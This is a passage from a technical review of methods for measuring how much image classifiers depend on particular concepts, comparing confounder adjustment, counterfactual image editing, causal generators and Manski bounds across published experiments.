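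p(y | do(t)) ≈ ∫ p(y | z, t) p(z) dz

Deshpande, Wang and colleagues later proposed a model of this kind that uses images and text as the proxies. This suits the hospital example, where the X-ray is evidence about the child's condition. In a classifier audit, however, a code that can reconstruct a street scene must contain the confounders, the cars, and everything the cars cause, such as their shadows, unless something in the model separates the confounders from the rest.

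*Identifiable Estimation of Causal Concept Effects under Visual Latent Confounding* addresses the problem that Goyal and colleagues raised for images with unlabelled confounders, such as the road in the street example. Its model, UnCoVAEr, learns a representation of these confounders from the images, with the labelled concepts and outcomes as additional information. The paper proves that, under assumptions it calls standard, the model identifies representations sufficient for backdoor adjustment. On handwritten digits (MorphoMNIST) and CelebA portraits, its estimates were less biased than those from feature adjustment, counterfactual methods and other latent-variable models.

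If the assumptions hold, this is an answer to the claim that adjustment requires a complete list of labelled concepts. Wu and Fukumizu (2021), in *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models*, give an idea of what such proofs usually need. Their own model, also a variational autoencoder, relies on these assumptions:

- Different codes always lead to different decoder outputs.
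- The numbers in the code are independent of one another, with bell-shaped distributions, once certain recorded variables are known.
- These recorded variables take enough different values, and the distribution of the code changes with them in sufficiently varied ways. A code of n numbers needs at least 2n + 1 values.

The model's decoder is then unique up to shifting and rescaling each number in the code. A single yes-or-no concept would not meet the last condition, because even a code of one number needs a concept with three values. Several concepts together could supply enough combinations of values, if the data contain those combinations.

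The independence condition can fail if the outcome is one of the recorded variables, as it is in UnCoVAEr. Suppose a classifier responds to roads and to daylight, which are otherwise unrelated. Its score, the outcome, is then a collider, so roads and daylight become dependent among images with the same score. A proof that includes the outcome among the recorded variables has to allow for this dependence or rule it out.

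Wu and Fukumizu also point out that a unique decoder does not by itself make the causal effect identifiable. They proved that their model identifies effects for the case without unobserved confounders, and left unobserved confounding for future work. An earlier preprint, *Intact-VAE* (2021), claimed theoretical results for unobserved confounding, but its abstract now opens with a note that the theory is flawed and that readers should avoid it.

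CEVAE has similar gaps. Its main theorem is that the model gives correct effects if it recovers the joint distribution of the hidden confounder and the recorded variables. Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, object that recovering this distribution is strictly speaking impossible, because different codes can explain the same data equally well. They therefore tested on simulated data with known effects whether CEVAE gets the effect right even if its code isn't the true confounder.

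In the simplest case, with linear relationships and bell-shaped distributions, a linear CEVAE with a one-number code provably finds the correct effect, given unlimited data and perfect training. When the code had a second, unnecessary number, some training runs ended with a wrong effect. The resulting models fitted the data as well as one with the correct effect, so an analyst would have no reason to prefer either. Wrong effects were rare with random starting values and did not occur with the full neural-network version, which tended to leave the extra numbers unused.

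When the true confounder was binary rather than normally distributed, CEVAE came reasonably close to the correct effect but never converged on it, however much data it had. An older analytical method did converge. In a test with a very noisy extra proxy, CEVAE failed with a one-dimensional code because it used the code to describe the noise, but it worked with a two-dimensional code. The right code length therefore depends on the data, and an analyst who doesn't know the true effect can't tell from the estimates which length is right.

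Rissanen and Marttinen also warn that when proxies are correlated for reasons unrelated to the confounder, a model may adjust for the proxies instead of the confounder. Photographs contain many such correlations because neighbouring pixels share the same surface, light and camera.

In the earlier example, adjusting for stop signs instead of busy streets gave cars an effect of 0.67, although the true effect was 0. But the same data on signs, cars and outputs could also arise if the stop signs themselves were the confounder, and then 0.67 would be correct. As Rissanen and Marttinen note, Kuroki and Pearl showed in 2014 that the same observed distribution can imply completely different effects under these two causal diagrams.

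Kuroki and Pearl also showed how to find the correct effect in some simple cases with two proxies that are independent of each other once the confounder is known. Traffic lights could be the second proxy if busy streets with stop signs were as likely to have traffic lights as busy streets without stop signs. This is doubtful, because a junction with one rarely needs the other. Independence is harder to judge for features learned by a network, because nobody knows exactly what each feature stands for.

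UnCoVAEr's proof may rest on assumptions that CEVAE lacks, so these criticisms do not refute it. But they show that a good fit to the data is no evidence that such assumptions hold. Benchmark results are no evidence either, because researchers can measure bias only where they already know the true effect. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) reports a synthetic experiment in which the researchers chose the distribution of the hidden confounder. Both their model and a competing one learned distributions that differed from it. The paper states that, under its assumptions, observational data in general identify neither the confounder nor its distribution. Its method therefore explores a range of possible confounders instead of trying to recover the true one.

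## Changing the concept in the image instead of adjusting

Backdoor adjustment relies on finding fair comparisons among existing photographs. Goyal and colleagues create the comparison instead. Anyone who can run a classifier can give it two versions of the same picture, one with a car and one without, and subtract one output from the other. This is an experiment, so it doesn't require a list of confounders, but the second version of the picture is hard to make.

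### Each picture as its own control

The earlier classifier outputs 0.1 + 0.6 · bicycle + 0.2 · road, and nobody has labelled the road. A photograph that shows a car, a bicycle and a road gets 0.9. If an editor removes only the car, the output stays at 0.9 because the bicycle and the road are still there. The difference is zero for every other photograph too, so the average is zero, which is the correct CaCE for "car". Adjusting for bicycles gave 0.10 because the road label was missing, but the editor doesn't need that label as long as the edit leaves the road unchanged.

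In the notation of the causal model, the calculation is

CaCE(C₀, f) = E[f(g(1, c, ε′)) − f(g(0, c, ε′))]

where c stands for all the other concepts, labelled or not, and ε′ for the remaining randomness in the image. Both pictures in a pair share c and ε′, so every confounder has the same value on both sides of the subtraction. Overlap is unnecessary as well. An editor can take the car out of a picture even if every bicycle in the collection comes with a car. But the analyst now needs a way to run g, the process that turns concepts into pixels, or a good imitation of it.

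When the analyst controls g, Goyal and colleagues call the average difference over such pairs the ground-truth CaCE. They first computed it for synthetic pictures of coloured bars, which a network classifies as horizontal or vertical. A program redraws each test picture with the bar in the other colour but the same position and width. In one version of the data, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network gave the same answers after the recolouring, so the ground-truth CaCE of colour was zero, although the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

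The experiment on more realistic images used the photographs of bathrooms and showers with a pasted object. It used these two classes because they are easy to confuse. When the scenes were easier to tell apart, the networks did not use the object, and its effect was zero. Every object in this collection was pasted in, so pasting is also the right g for it. In an ordinary photograph, a pasted dog would have the wrong lighting and no shadow, and a classifier might respond to that instead of to the dog.

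### Two estimates from one generator

Nobody can rerun the process that produced an ordinary photograph, so Goyal and colleagues train a conditional generator, a model that produces images given chosen concept values. Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder built like CEVAE, except that it encodes and reconstructs images, and its encoder and decoder also receive the image's concept and class labels. The decoder gets the concept from its label, so the encoder's code can describe everything else. After training, the analyst can change the concept label while keeping the code and the class label fixed.

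The first estimator, Dec-CaCE, uses only the decoder:

1. The analyst draws a random code z and picks a class label.
2. The decoder produces two images from them, one with the concept label set to 1 and one with it set to 0.
3. The classifier scores both images, and the analyst subtracts the second score from the first.
4. The average over many random codes is the estimate.

EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image. The encoder turns it into a code, and the decoder produces a new image from that code with the concept label reversed. The analyst compares the classifier's outputs for the two images, and can do this for a single image or only for those the classifier gets wrong. For example, one classifier learned to tell women from men on portraits in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave a portrait with glasses a 0.88 probability of showing a woman. Without the glasses,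 the probability fell to 0.40, an effect of 0.48. For a classifier trained on portraits in which 60% of the women and 40% of the men wore glasses, a much weaker correlation, removing the glasses from another portrait lowered the probability only from 0.94 to 0.92.

Unlike Dec-CaCE, EncDec-CaCE has the weakness of comparing a real image with a generated one. Suppose generated images score 0.1 lower than real ones with the same content. The effect then looks 0.1 too large when the original image has the concept and 0.1 too small when it doesn't. These errors cancel if half of the images have the concept, but if three quarters have it, the average effect looks 0.05 too large.

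A simple check is to reconstruct each image without editing it and see whether the classifier's output changes. *PRISM* (2025), a paper on editing medical images, reports that the classifier's raw scores hardly changed between the originals and their reconstructions.

### Results where the true effect is known

In the bar and pasted-object experiments, Goyal and colleagues varied how often the concept appeared in each class, trained a classifier on each version of the data, and compared every estimate with the ground truth. The second column below shows how often horizontal and vertical bars were red, or how often the object appeared in bathrooms and showers.

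| Images | Concept frequency in the two classes | True CaCE | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
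| Rooms | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.49 | 0.944 |
| Rooms | 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |

Dec-CaCE was never more than 0.061 from the truth. ConExp was too high in every row. On the bars, its values mainly reflect the data, so we can learn almost nothing about the network from them. If both orientations were equally common, a classifier that was always right and ignored colour would have a ConExp of 0.20, 0.64, 0.96 and 0.98 in the four versions, close to the measured 0.21, 0.69, 0.97 and 1.00.

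Nobody could have guessed the networks' real dependence on colour from the data either. It was zero when red made up 90% of one class and 10% of the other, and 0.47 when the shares were 98% and 2%.

EncDec-CaCE usually found only about half of the effect. The shortfall varied, so an auditor could not correct for it by doubling the estimate. With frequencies of 99% and 50%, EncDec-CaCE found a tenth of the effect on the bars and nearly nine tenths of it in the rooms. Part of the reason may be that about three quarters of the images in these two versions have the concept, so a difference between real and generated images would not cancel. This cannot explain the halving in the other versions, where half of the images have the concept. Goyal and colleagues note that Dec-CaCE did better but don't explain why.

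The TCAV column is on a different scale from the others. CaCE is a difference between two outputs, so it ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no effect. TCAV is a share of images, so a score of 0.723 can't be read as a fivefold overestimate of a true effect of 0.13.

TCAV ranked the four room classifiers correctly, but its scores ranged only from 0.944 to 1.000 for effects between 0.328 and 0.694, so they were of little use for telling a moderate effect from a large one. The first row of the table is stronger evidence against TCAV. The network ignored colour, so a step towards red should have raised the network's score about half the time, but the TCAV score was 0.76.

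The third experiment used coloured handwritten digits. Each digit had a typical colour, and the colours of individual images varied around it by an amount σ. When σ is small, colour nearly identifies the digit. The classifier has ten outputs, so Goyal and colleagues averaged the absolute change in probability over all ten. If changing the colour moved the classifier from certainty that the digit is a 3 to certainty that it is an 8, two of the ten probabilities would change by 1 and the rest by 0, so the largest possible effect is 2/10 = 0.2.

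The true effect of colour fell from 0.094, nearly half of the maximum, at the smallest σ (0.02) to 0.058 at the largest (0.05). Dec-CaCE was within 0.003 of the truth at all seven values of σ, and EncDec-CaCE within 0.005. ConExp overestimated the effect by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. More complex classifiers tended to depend more on colour. Giving the generator a convolutional encoder, which suits images better than a simpler one, brought the estimates 8–49% closer to the truth.

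These results show that a generator can separate a concept from something correlated with it. But in all three experiments, the concept was correlated only with the class, and the generator was given the class label. An analyst with the same label could have compared red and green bars within each orientation, which is backdoor adjustment. Only a few comparisons would have had little data, such as those that needed green horizontal bars when 99% were red. The argument for editing images depends on unlabelled confounders, and these experiments contain none.

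### Blonde hair, where nobody knows the true effect

In the fourth experiment, which comes closer to that case, Goyal and colleagues trained networks to tell women from men in CelebA portraits and measured the effect of blonde hair. They selected the training portraits so that blonde hair was more common among the women, but in real portraits make-up, hairstyle and lighting are also correlated with hair colour. No program can redraw a celebrity with different hair and everything else unchanged, so as a reference they used StarGAN, a generator that changes chosen attributes of a portrait.

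| Blonde women / blonde men | StarGAN reference | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.152 | 0.755 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.376 | 0.953 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.468 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.642 | 0.978 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.448 | 0.537 | 0.440 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 | 1.000 |

Both estimators are much closer to the reference than ConExp is. However, StarGAN is itself a trained generator, so the table compares one model's edits with another's. Goyal and colleagues chose it because its blonde portraits look realistic, but a portrait can still look realistic if the edit also added lipstick. If the classifier responds to the lipstick, the reference effect of hair includes that response.

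The reference also uses the same calculation as EncDec-CaCE, except that it compares each real portrait with its StarGAN version instead of the autoencoder's version. EncDec-CaCE agrees with the reference to within 0.010 in every row, while Dec-CaCE is up to 0.089 away. But on the bars and the rooms, where the truth was known, Dec-CaCE was more accurate than EncDec-CaCE in nearly every comparison. Either EncDec-CaCE works much better on faces, or it shares some of its errors with the reference. It can't have missed half of the effect in the last row, because twice 0.513 exceeds the maximum of 1, but a smaller shared error would go unnoticed.

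Hair remains difficult to edit. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) tested 40 edits with newer editors that follow written instructions. It measured over-editing, meaning changes to parts of the picture that the instruction did not mention, and compared it between groups of people. In almost all of the editors, changes to hair, including its colour, produced the largest differences between groups. If an editor altered women's faces more than men's while recolouring their hair, a gender classifier would probably react to the faces as well as the hair.

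One precaution is to restrict where the editor can work. To study hair length in CelebA, *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used 160 portraits that the researchers had painted over by hand, using hair colour to add hair and background colour to remove it. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then made the painted areas look natural and left the rest of each portrait unchanged. This protects the face, but somebody has to paint every portrait by hand, and it would not work for a concept such as age that shows everywhere in the picture.

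### Two diagnostic tests

Without a true value to compare with, an analyst can at least check whether the generator behaves sensibly. Goyal and colleagues propose two tests:

- The label test treats the class itself as the concept. Turning a 3 into an 8 should have a large effect on a classifier that recognises digits.
- The dummy test uses a random yes-or-no concept that is independent of everything else. Changing it should have no effect.

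On the coloured digits, the label test gave 0.152, compared with the ceiling of 0.2, and the dummy test gave 0.003. According to the paper, passing the tests does not make an estimate correct, although failing suggests that it is badly wrong.

The tests are weak because neither checks for the most important error. Image generators can learn the confounding in their training data. Suppose one has learned from the street photographs to add roads along with cars, and draws a road in 80% of its pictures with a car and 30% of those without. It passes the label test because adding a bicycle raises the output by at least 0.6. It also passes the dummy test, because a random label isn't correlated with anything in the photographs, so there is no false association to learn. But its estimate for cars is 0.10 instead of 0, the same error as adjusting for bicycles but not roads.

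A generator that wrongly changed the colour along with the digit would probably score higher on the label test than one that changed only the digit, because both changes would push the classifier the same way. A faithful generator can also score below the ceiling, because the digit classifiers depended partly on colour and a new digit in the old colour might not fully shift their predictions. The shortfall from 0.2 to 0.152 could therefore come from the generator, the classifier or both.

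A more demanding test would use a concept that correlates with the class but that the classifier is known to ignore. Colour in the 60% / 40% version of the bars is such a concept, and Dec-CaCE did well on it, estimating its effect at 0.02. For ordinary photographs, an analyst would seldom know in advance whether a classifier ignores a correlated concept, because finding that out is usually the purpose of the audit.

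### Edited chest X-rays

Much of the recent work on edited images concerns medicine, where a classifier that depends on the wrong feature can harm patients. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal et al., 2026) studies classifiers that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Patients with a severe effusion are less mobile, so staff more often X-ray them lying down, with the beam passing front to back, than standing up, with the beam passing back to front. A classifier can therefore learn to predict effusion from signs of the beam's direction instead of from the fluid.

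Xing and colleagues simulated ten levels of correlation between view and effusion and compared the resulting classifiers. They then used their editor to change only the view of each X-ray. The edit changed the effusion prediction in 11% of cases when the data had no correlation, and in 47% at the strongest level. The classifiers' AUC on real images (the chance that a classifier ranks a random image with effusion above a random one without it) stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the growing dependence on the view, because relying on the view improves accuracy on test images with the same correlation.

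The 11% baseline probably includes cases in which the editor altered the fluid as well as the view. In a separate test of the editor, another classifier found that the effusion status was unchanged in 73% of X-rays after edits to the view, compared with 83% after edits to the patient's apparent age. Some of the apparent changes in status must be that classifier's own mistakes. Still, the rise from 11% to 47% is better evidence than the 47% alone, because a fault in the editor should affect the unbiased classifier too.

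The share of changed predictions also differs from CaCE because it counts how often an output crosses the decision threshold in either direction. If changing the view turned 20% of the predictions from negative to positive and another 20% from positive to negative, the share would be 40%, while CaCE, an average effect, could be close to zero. An auditor may prefer the share for checking whether patients can be misdiagnosed, but needs the average to find out whether lying down raises the predicted risk.

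Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, added diseases to X-rays instead of changing the view. They started from images without any abnormal finding and used a diffusion model to add one, such as a lung mass. This changed the predictions of all four existing classifiers they tested, even for diseases they had not added. For example, adding a lung mass raised the Ark+ classifier's predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use one disease as a shortcut to another.

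Cooke and colleagues checked their editor more carefully than most. Two radiology readers examined 800 edited images without knowing what the editor had tried to add. They judged 93% of the images realistic, and for six of the eight diseases the intended finding was present in 89–99% of cases. The researchers dropped the other two diseases from the rest of the study.

But the readers also found unrequested enlarged hearts in 92% of the images with added fluid in the lungs (oedema) and in 35–50% of the images with each of the other diseases. The link with oedema makes medical sense because heart failure causes both. Even if a classifier reported an enlarged heart exactly when there was one, adding a lung mass would raise its average output by 0.35 to 0.50, and the test would wrongly count this as a shortcut.

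The readers saw few unrelated additions apart from enlarged hearts and oedema. This makes a rise in the hernia score after the editor adds oedema more convincing. Differences between the classifiers are also more convincing because all four received the same edited images. Adding a disease changed the other predictions less in a classifier trained on data from a single source than in the same kind of classifier trained on several collections.

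### Edits in small steps and without a generator

An edit can also be gradual. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, extend CaCE to a series of pictures in which a property changes little by little. They give the example of a young person whose hair turns from brown to grey to white. A classifier for age might predict a higher age for grey hair and then a lower one again for white, since some young people bleach their hair. The difference between brown and white could be zero although hair colour matters a great deal. Their score is therefore the average size of the change from one step to the next:

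E[|∇ₓf|] ≈ (1/n) · Σₓ |∇ₓf(Iₓ)|

where Iₓ is the picture with the property at level x and n is the number of levels. A score of 0.01 means that the output moves by about one percentage point per step. To separate real effects from noise, they shuffle the order of the pictures 10,000 times and check whether the score for the true order stands out.

For their first test, they trained one network on dark cats and light dogs, another on light cats and dark dogs, and a third on ordinary pictures. The first network classified 94% of pictures correctly when the colours matched its training data and 46% when they were reversed, so it clearly depended on fur colour. A diffusion model then darkened a dog's fur step by step. The predictions of both biased networks changed along the way, while the ordinary network's did not. The scores were much less informative, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks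 and 0.0099 for the ordinary one, because a network's output can move almost as much without crossing the threshold. Statistical significance did not help either, because even an effect of 0.00006 for background brightness was significant.

Their test on skin images gave a much clearer result, and it did not need a generator. Some photographs of harmless moles contain coloured patches stuck to the skin, so a classifier may learn that a patch means a harmless mole. Penzel and Denzler trained four types of network on data in which half of the harmless moles had a patch, and again on data without patches. They then blended patches into ten photographs of melanomas, with five different patches each:

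| Network | Score after training with patches | Score after training without patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00531 | 0.00061 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00495 | 0.00018 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00519 | 0.00001 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00208 | 0.00016 |

The patches had at least eight times as much influence on the networks that had learned from them. On average, a patch led the biased ResNet18 to classify a melanoma as harmless. This test is close to the hospital's question about plasters, and its result is easy to trust because the researchers chose exactly which pixels to change. A real patch could also cover part of the melanoma or cast a shadow, and blending a patch into the image only partly reproduces these effects.

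The same paper reports an intervention in the physical world. Penzel and Denzler put three toy animals on a turntable, photographed them from all sides and gave the photographs to CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. CLIP matched the animals to their names best when they stood sideways to the camera and worst when they faced towards or away from it. Here the real g produced the pictures, with the correct light and shadows, while the toy, the room and the camera stayed the same. Few concepts are this easy to change. For example, a researcher can't photograph the same person at 30 and at 70 on the same day.

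### Removing objects and searching for concepts

The methods so far need an analyst who already suspects a particular concept. *OCCAM* also automates the choice of concept. One model lists the concepts it finds in an image, another marks the pixels of each, and a third erases those pixels and fills the gap. *OCCAM* measures a concept's contribution as the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence. On 15,380 images, removing one concept lowered the confidence of three classifiers by 47–52% on average, and removing the most important concept in each image lowered it by 94–96%.

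These drops are large partly because the list can include the object the classifier is supposed to recognise. For a picture of a macaw, the concepts included "parrot", "tropical bird" and "plumage". Erasing the parrot also erases the beak and the eyes, so the other concepts do not stay fixed as CaCE requires, and the classifier predictably no longer recognises the macaw. The same applies to the results for CLIP and similar models, where removing a single influential concept lowered their accuracy from 64–78% to 22–29%.

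To rule out visible traces of the erasing, *OCCAM* compares the overall statistics of the edited images with those of the originals and finds them very similar. But a classifier could still respond to a faint blur in individual images where the object used to be. Erasing also measures the concept's effect only in images that contained it, whereas computing CaCE would also require adding the concept to the others.

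*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) uses a language model to run the whole investigation. The agent proposes a feature that a classifier might depend on, edits or generates pictures to test this, and revises its hypothesis if the results disagree. The researchers tested it on 130 classifiers built with a known dependence, such as a bird detector that gives a lower score when there is no beach. The agent's descriptions improved with each round. On existing systems, it found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

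To check a conclusion, the agent has a text-to-image model generate one set of pictures with the feature and another without it, then compares their average scores. Unlike Goyal and colleagues' pairs, these pictures are not matched. The generator may add a blackboard, pupils and a stack of books when asked for a teacher in a classroom, and leave them all out when asked for a teacher elsewhere. The comparison is then a ConExp on generated images, with the generator's correlations in place of those in the photographs. The agent's edits to individual pictures during its investigation are better evidence, because most of the picture stays the same.

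## Image generators trained on confounded data

An image generator that has learned to draw roads along with cars brings back the confounding that the analyst hoped to avoid by editing images. Making the generator fit its training data more closely doesn't help, because the training photographs show cars with roads.

### Why a perfect fit is not enough

In the earlier example, the unlabelled road is visible in 80% of the photographs with a car and 30% of those without. A generator that receives the car and bicycle labels and a random number u between 0 and 1 can reproduce these frequencies exactly with two rules:

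- If the picture has a car, draw a road whenever u is below 0.8.
- If the picture has no car, draw a road whenever u is below 0.3.

When an analyst removes the car and keeps u fixed, the road also disappears if u is between 0.3 and 0.8, which is half the time. This accounts for the false effect of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

Other rules would give the same average. Write G(c, z) for the picture that a generator draws from the concept label c and its remaining inputs z. In a standard conditional autoencoder, z has the same distribution whatever the label is. If such a generator fits the data perfectly, then

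E[f(G(1, z))] = E[f(I) | C = 1]

and the same holds for C = 0. With the car label alone, the difference between the two averages is therefore ConExp, or 0.58 for this classifier. If the generator also receives the bicycle label, the result is the estimate adjusted for bicycles, 0.10. Improving the fit brings the estimate closer to these confounded numbers.

The generator G matches a true intervention only if z encodes every other cause of the image, such as the road, the bicycles and the light, and G keeps them all fixed when c changes. Averaging over the distribution of z in the whole collection then gives CaCE. But roads and cars occur together, so a z that encodes the road must be correlated with the car label in the training data, which the standard design rules out. The generator needs an extra component that models how the hidden inputs z make cars more likely.

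Chen, Ruan and Zhang tested three common types of generator in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*. Their pictures show a handwritten 0 or 1 on a green or blue background. A hidden binary variable, which equals 1 in 40% of cases, influences both the digit and the background color. The digit is a 1 in 70% of the pictures where the variable is 0 and in 30% of those where it is 1. The background is blue whenever the variable and the digit differ.

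As a result, 78% of the 1s in the data have a blue background. If somebody chose the digit without regard to the coin, only 60% would. Three image generators trained on the data learned this correlation. A variational autoencoder (VAE) drew a blue background behind 81% of its 1s, a diffusion model behind 77%, and a GAN, whose generator learns to fool a second network trained to detect fakes, behind 79%.

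### Generators with a causal graph

One response is to build a causal graph into the generator. In CausalGAN, a portrait generator by Kocaoglu and colleagues, one part generates labels in the order of a supplied graph and another generates an image from them. To intervene, the analyst overwrites one label, and the model recomputes only the labels that depend on it. A later model, DeepSCM, also infers the random influences behind an existing image so that it can edit that image. CausalVAE learns the relations between labelled concepts but assumes they are linear. Pan and Bareinboim object that many models of this kind assume no unobserved confounding among the concepts.

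The graph helps only with labelled concepts. In the street example, it would let the analyst switch the cars without changing the bicycles. But the part that draws the picture would still add the unlabelled road along with the cars, so the estimate would again be 0.10.

A structural generator that makes people older also turns some of their hair grey, so it gives the total effect of age instead of CaCE. The analyst can get CaCE by setting every label by hand, but then the arrows between the labels make no difference.

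*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) argues that a prompt supplies no causal structure, so the model relies on correlations in its training data and even a minor edit can have spurious side effects. For example, an instruction to make someone older doesn't specify whether their hair should turn grey.

*Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations* (Markham, Hirsch et al., 2025) avoids the need for a supplied graph by giving an existing generator an extra module, which learns to change one concept at a time. On rendered 3D objects, the distance between generated pictures with one changed concept and real examples was 0.014 with the module and 0.049 without it. But the proof behind the method requires data from interventions on each concept separately. For street photographs, this could be a collection in which somebody had added or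 removed cars at random. An auditor with this collection could compute CaCE from it without a generator.

### Guarantees for chosen features

Pan and Bareinboim's augmented neural causal model (ANCM) allows for hidden confounders between the labelled features. Each feature has its own small network, which receives the features that cause it and some random numbers. Two confounded features share a random number. Another network generates the image, and an encoder infers the random numbers from an existing image. To edit the image, the analyst keeps these numbers fixed, changes one feature and lets the model recompute whatever depends on it.

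The exact distribution of edited images is not identifiable, so Pan and Bareinboim offer a weaker guarantee, which covers a "care set" of labelled features chosen by the user. If the model follows the correct causal diagram and exactly reproduces the distribution of labels and images, the behaviour of these features after an edit stays within the narrowest range that the data and the diagram imply. In their portraits, a young man without grey hair must remain a man when an edit makes him older, and his chance of grey hair must be between 25% and 50%, so an editor that never changes the hair falls outside the range.

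The ANCM was tested on images of red and green digits, some with a blue bar across the top. Digit and colour are confounded, and both influence the bar, but the bar influences neither. Removing the bar from a green 1 should therefore change nothing else. A conditional VAE often also turned the digit red or changed it to a larger number, as did a structural model that ignores hidden confounding. The ANCM removed only the bar. Of the tasks tested, this is the closest to what CaCE requires, and a simpler model that treats all the features as independent did equally well on it. The ANCM's advantage appeared when the edited feature had effects of its own. Turning a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should keep it red and remove the bar at least 66% of the time, and only the ANCM met that threshold.

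A care set can contain only labelled features. In the street example, the guarantee would cover cars and bicycles, but it would not limit how often the model adds or removes the unlabelled road.

### What the data allow without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski showed in 1990 how to bound an effect without any assumption about confounding. In the first street example, half of the photographs contain a car, with an average output of 0.82, and the other half average 0.18. To find the average if every scene had a car, we can use the 0.82 for the scenes that already have one. For the others, we know only that the classifier's score would be between 0 and 1. If a is their unknown average with a car added, and b is the unknown average of the car scenes with the car removed, then

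E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] = 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5a, which is between 0.41 and 0.91

E[f(I) | do(C = 0)] = 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5b, which is between 0.09 and 0.59

The effect can therefore be anything from 0.41 − 0.59 = −0.18 to 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82. This range includes both the true effect of 0 and the ConExp of 0.64.

For a yes-or-no concept and scores between 0 and 1, the range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, however many photographs there are. For bicycles it runs from −0.10 to 0.90, so without further assumptions an auditor could not show that the bicycle classifier responds to bicycles. Labels for other concepts don't narrow the range unless the analyst assumes that those concepts account for at least some of the confounding.

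Other assumptions narrow the range a little. If the classifier always outputs between 0.1 and 0.9, the effect of cars is between −0.08 and 0.72. If adding a car can never lower the score, the effect is between 0 and 0.82, but this assumption fails when cars hide bicycles.

An auditor can run the classifier on any picture, so a and b are unknown only because nobody knows what the altered scenes would look like. A generator supplies its own pictures of those scenes. In this example, these pictures determine half of each average.

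### CAUVADE

Most generators produce one answer from this range, but Chen, Ruan and Zhang's model, CAUVADE, is meant to produce several. It represents the hidden confounder as one of a set of classes, eight in the main experiments. Each class has its own bell-shaped distribution of codes, and the class and code together influence both the concept and the rest of the picture. To simulate an intervention, the model draws a class and a code at their overall frequencies, sets the concept and generates the image.

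A confounder matters only through the concept value it leads to and how the scene would change under each possible value. Scenes that are nearly alike in both respects can therefore share a class, even though real confounders may not come in classes. Chen, Ruan and Zhang prove that, under certain continuity assumptions, enough classes can approximate both the observed images and the images after an intervention as closely as desired.

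They then train the model several times, varying the weight γ on a term that rewards uncertainty about an image's class. Near the best fit, the training loss is almost flat, so a small γ shifts the predictions in proportion to γ but raises the loss only in proportion to γ². The proof covers only small values of γ, but the experiments use values up to 100.

The table compares results for the coloured digits and CelebA portraits. In the portraits, the concept is youth, the outcome is heavy make-up, and the hidden confounder is whether annotators found the person attractive. The researchers selected 10,000 portraits so that 90% of the attractive people and 10% of the others were young. The true values come from a second selection in which youth was independent of attractiveness. No model received labels for the background colour or the make-up, although the ANCM is designed to use them.

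| | Blue background: digit 0 | Digit 1 | Difference | Heavy make-up: old | Young | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed data | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.31 | −0.15 |
| True intervention | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| VAE | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| GAN | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.36 | −0.05 |
| Diffusion model | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.35 | −0.16 |
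| ANCM | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| CAUVADE, γ = 0 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| CAUVADE, γ = 1 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.51 | −0.06 |
| CAUVADE, γ = 10 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| CAUVADE, γ = 100 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| Manski bounds | 0.28 to 0.82 | 0.42 to 0.88 | −0.40 to 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.67 | −0.59 to 0.41 |

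CAUVADE's predictions vary with γ and all lie within the Manski bounds. They spread around the true value for digit 1 and for young people, but all four are too high for digit 0 and for old people.

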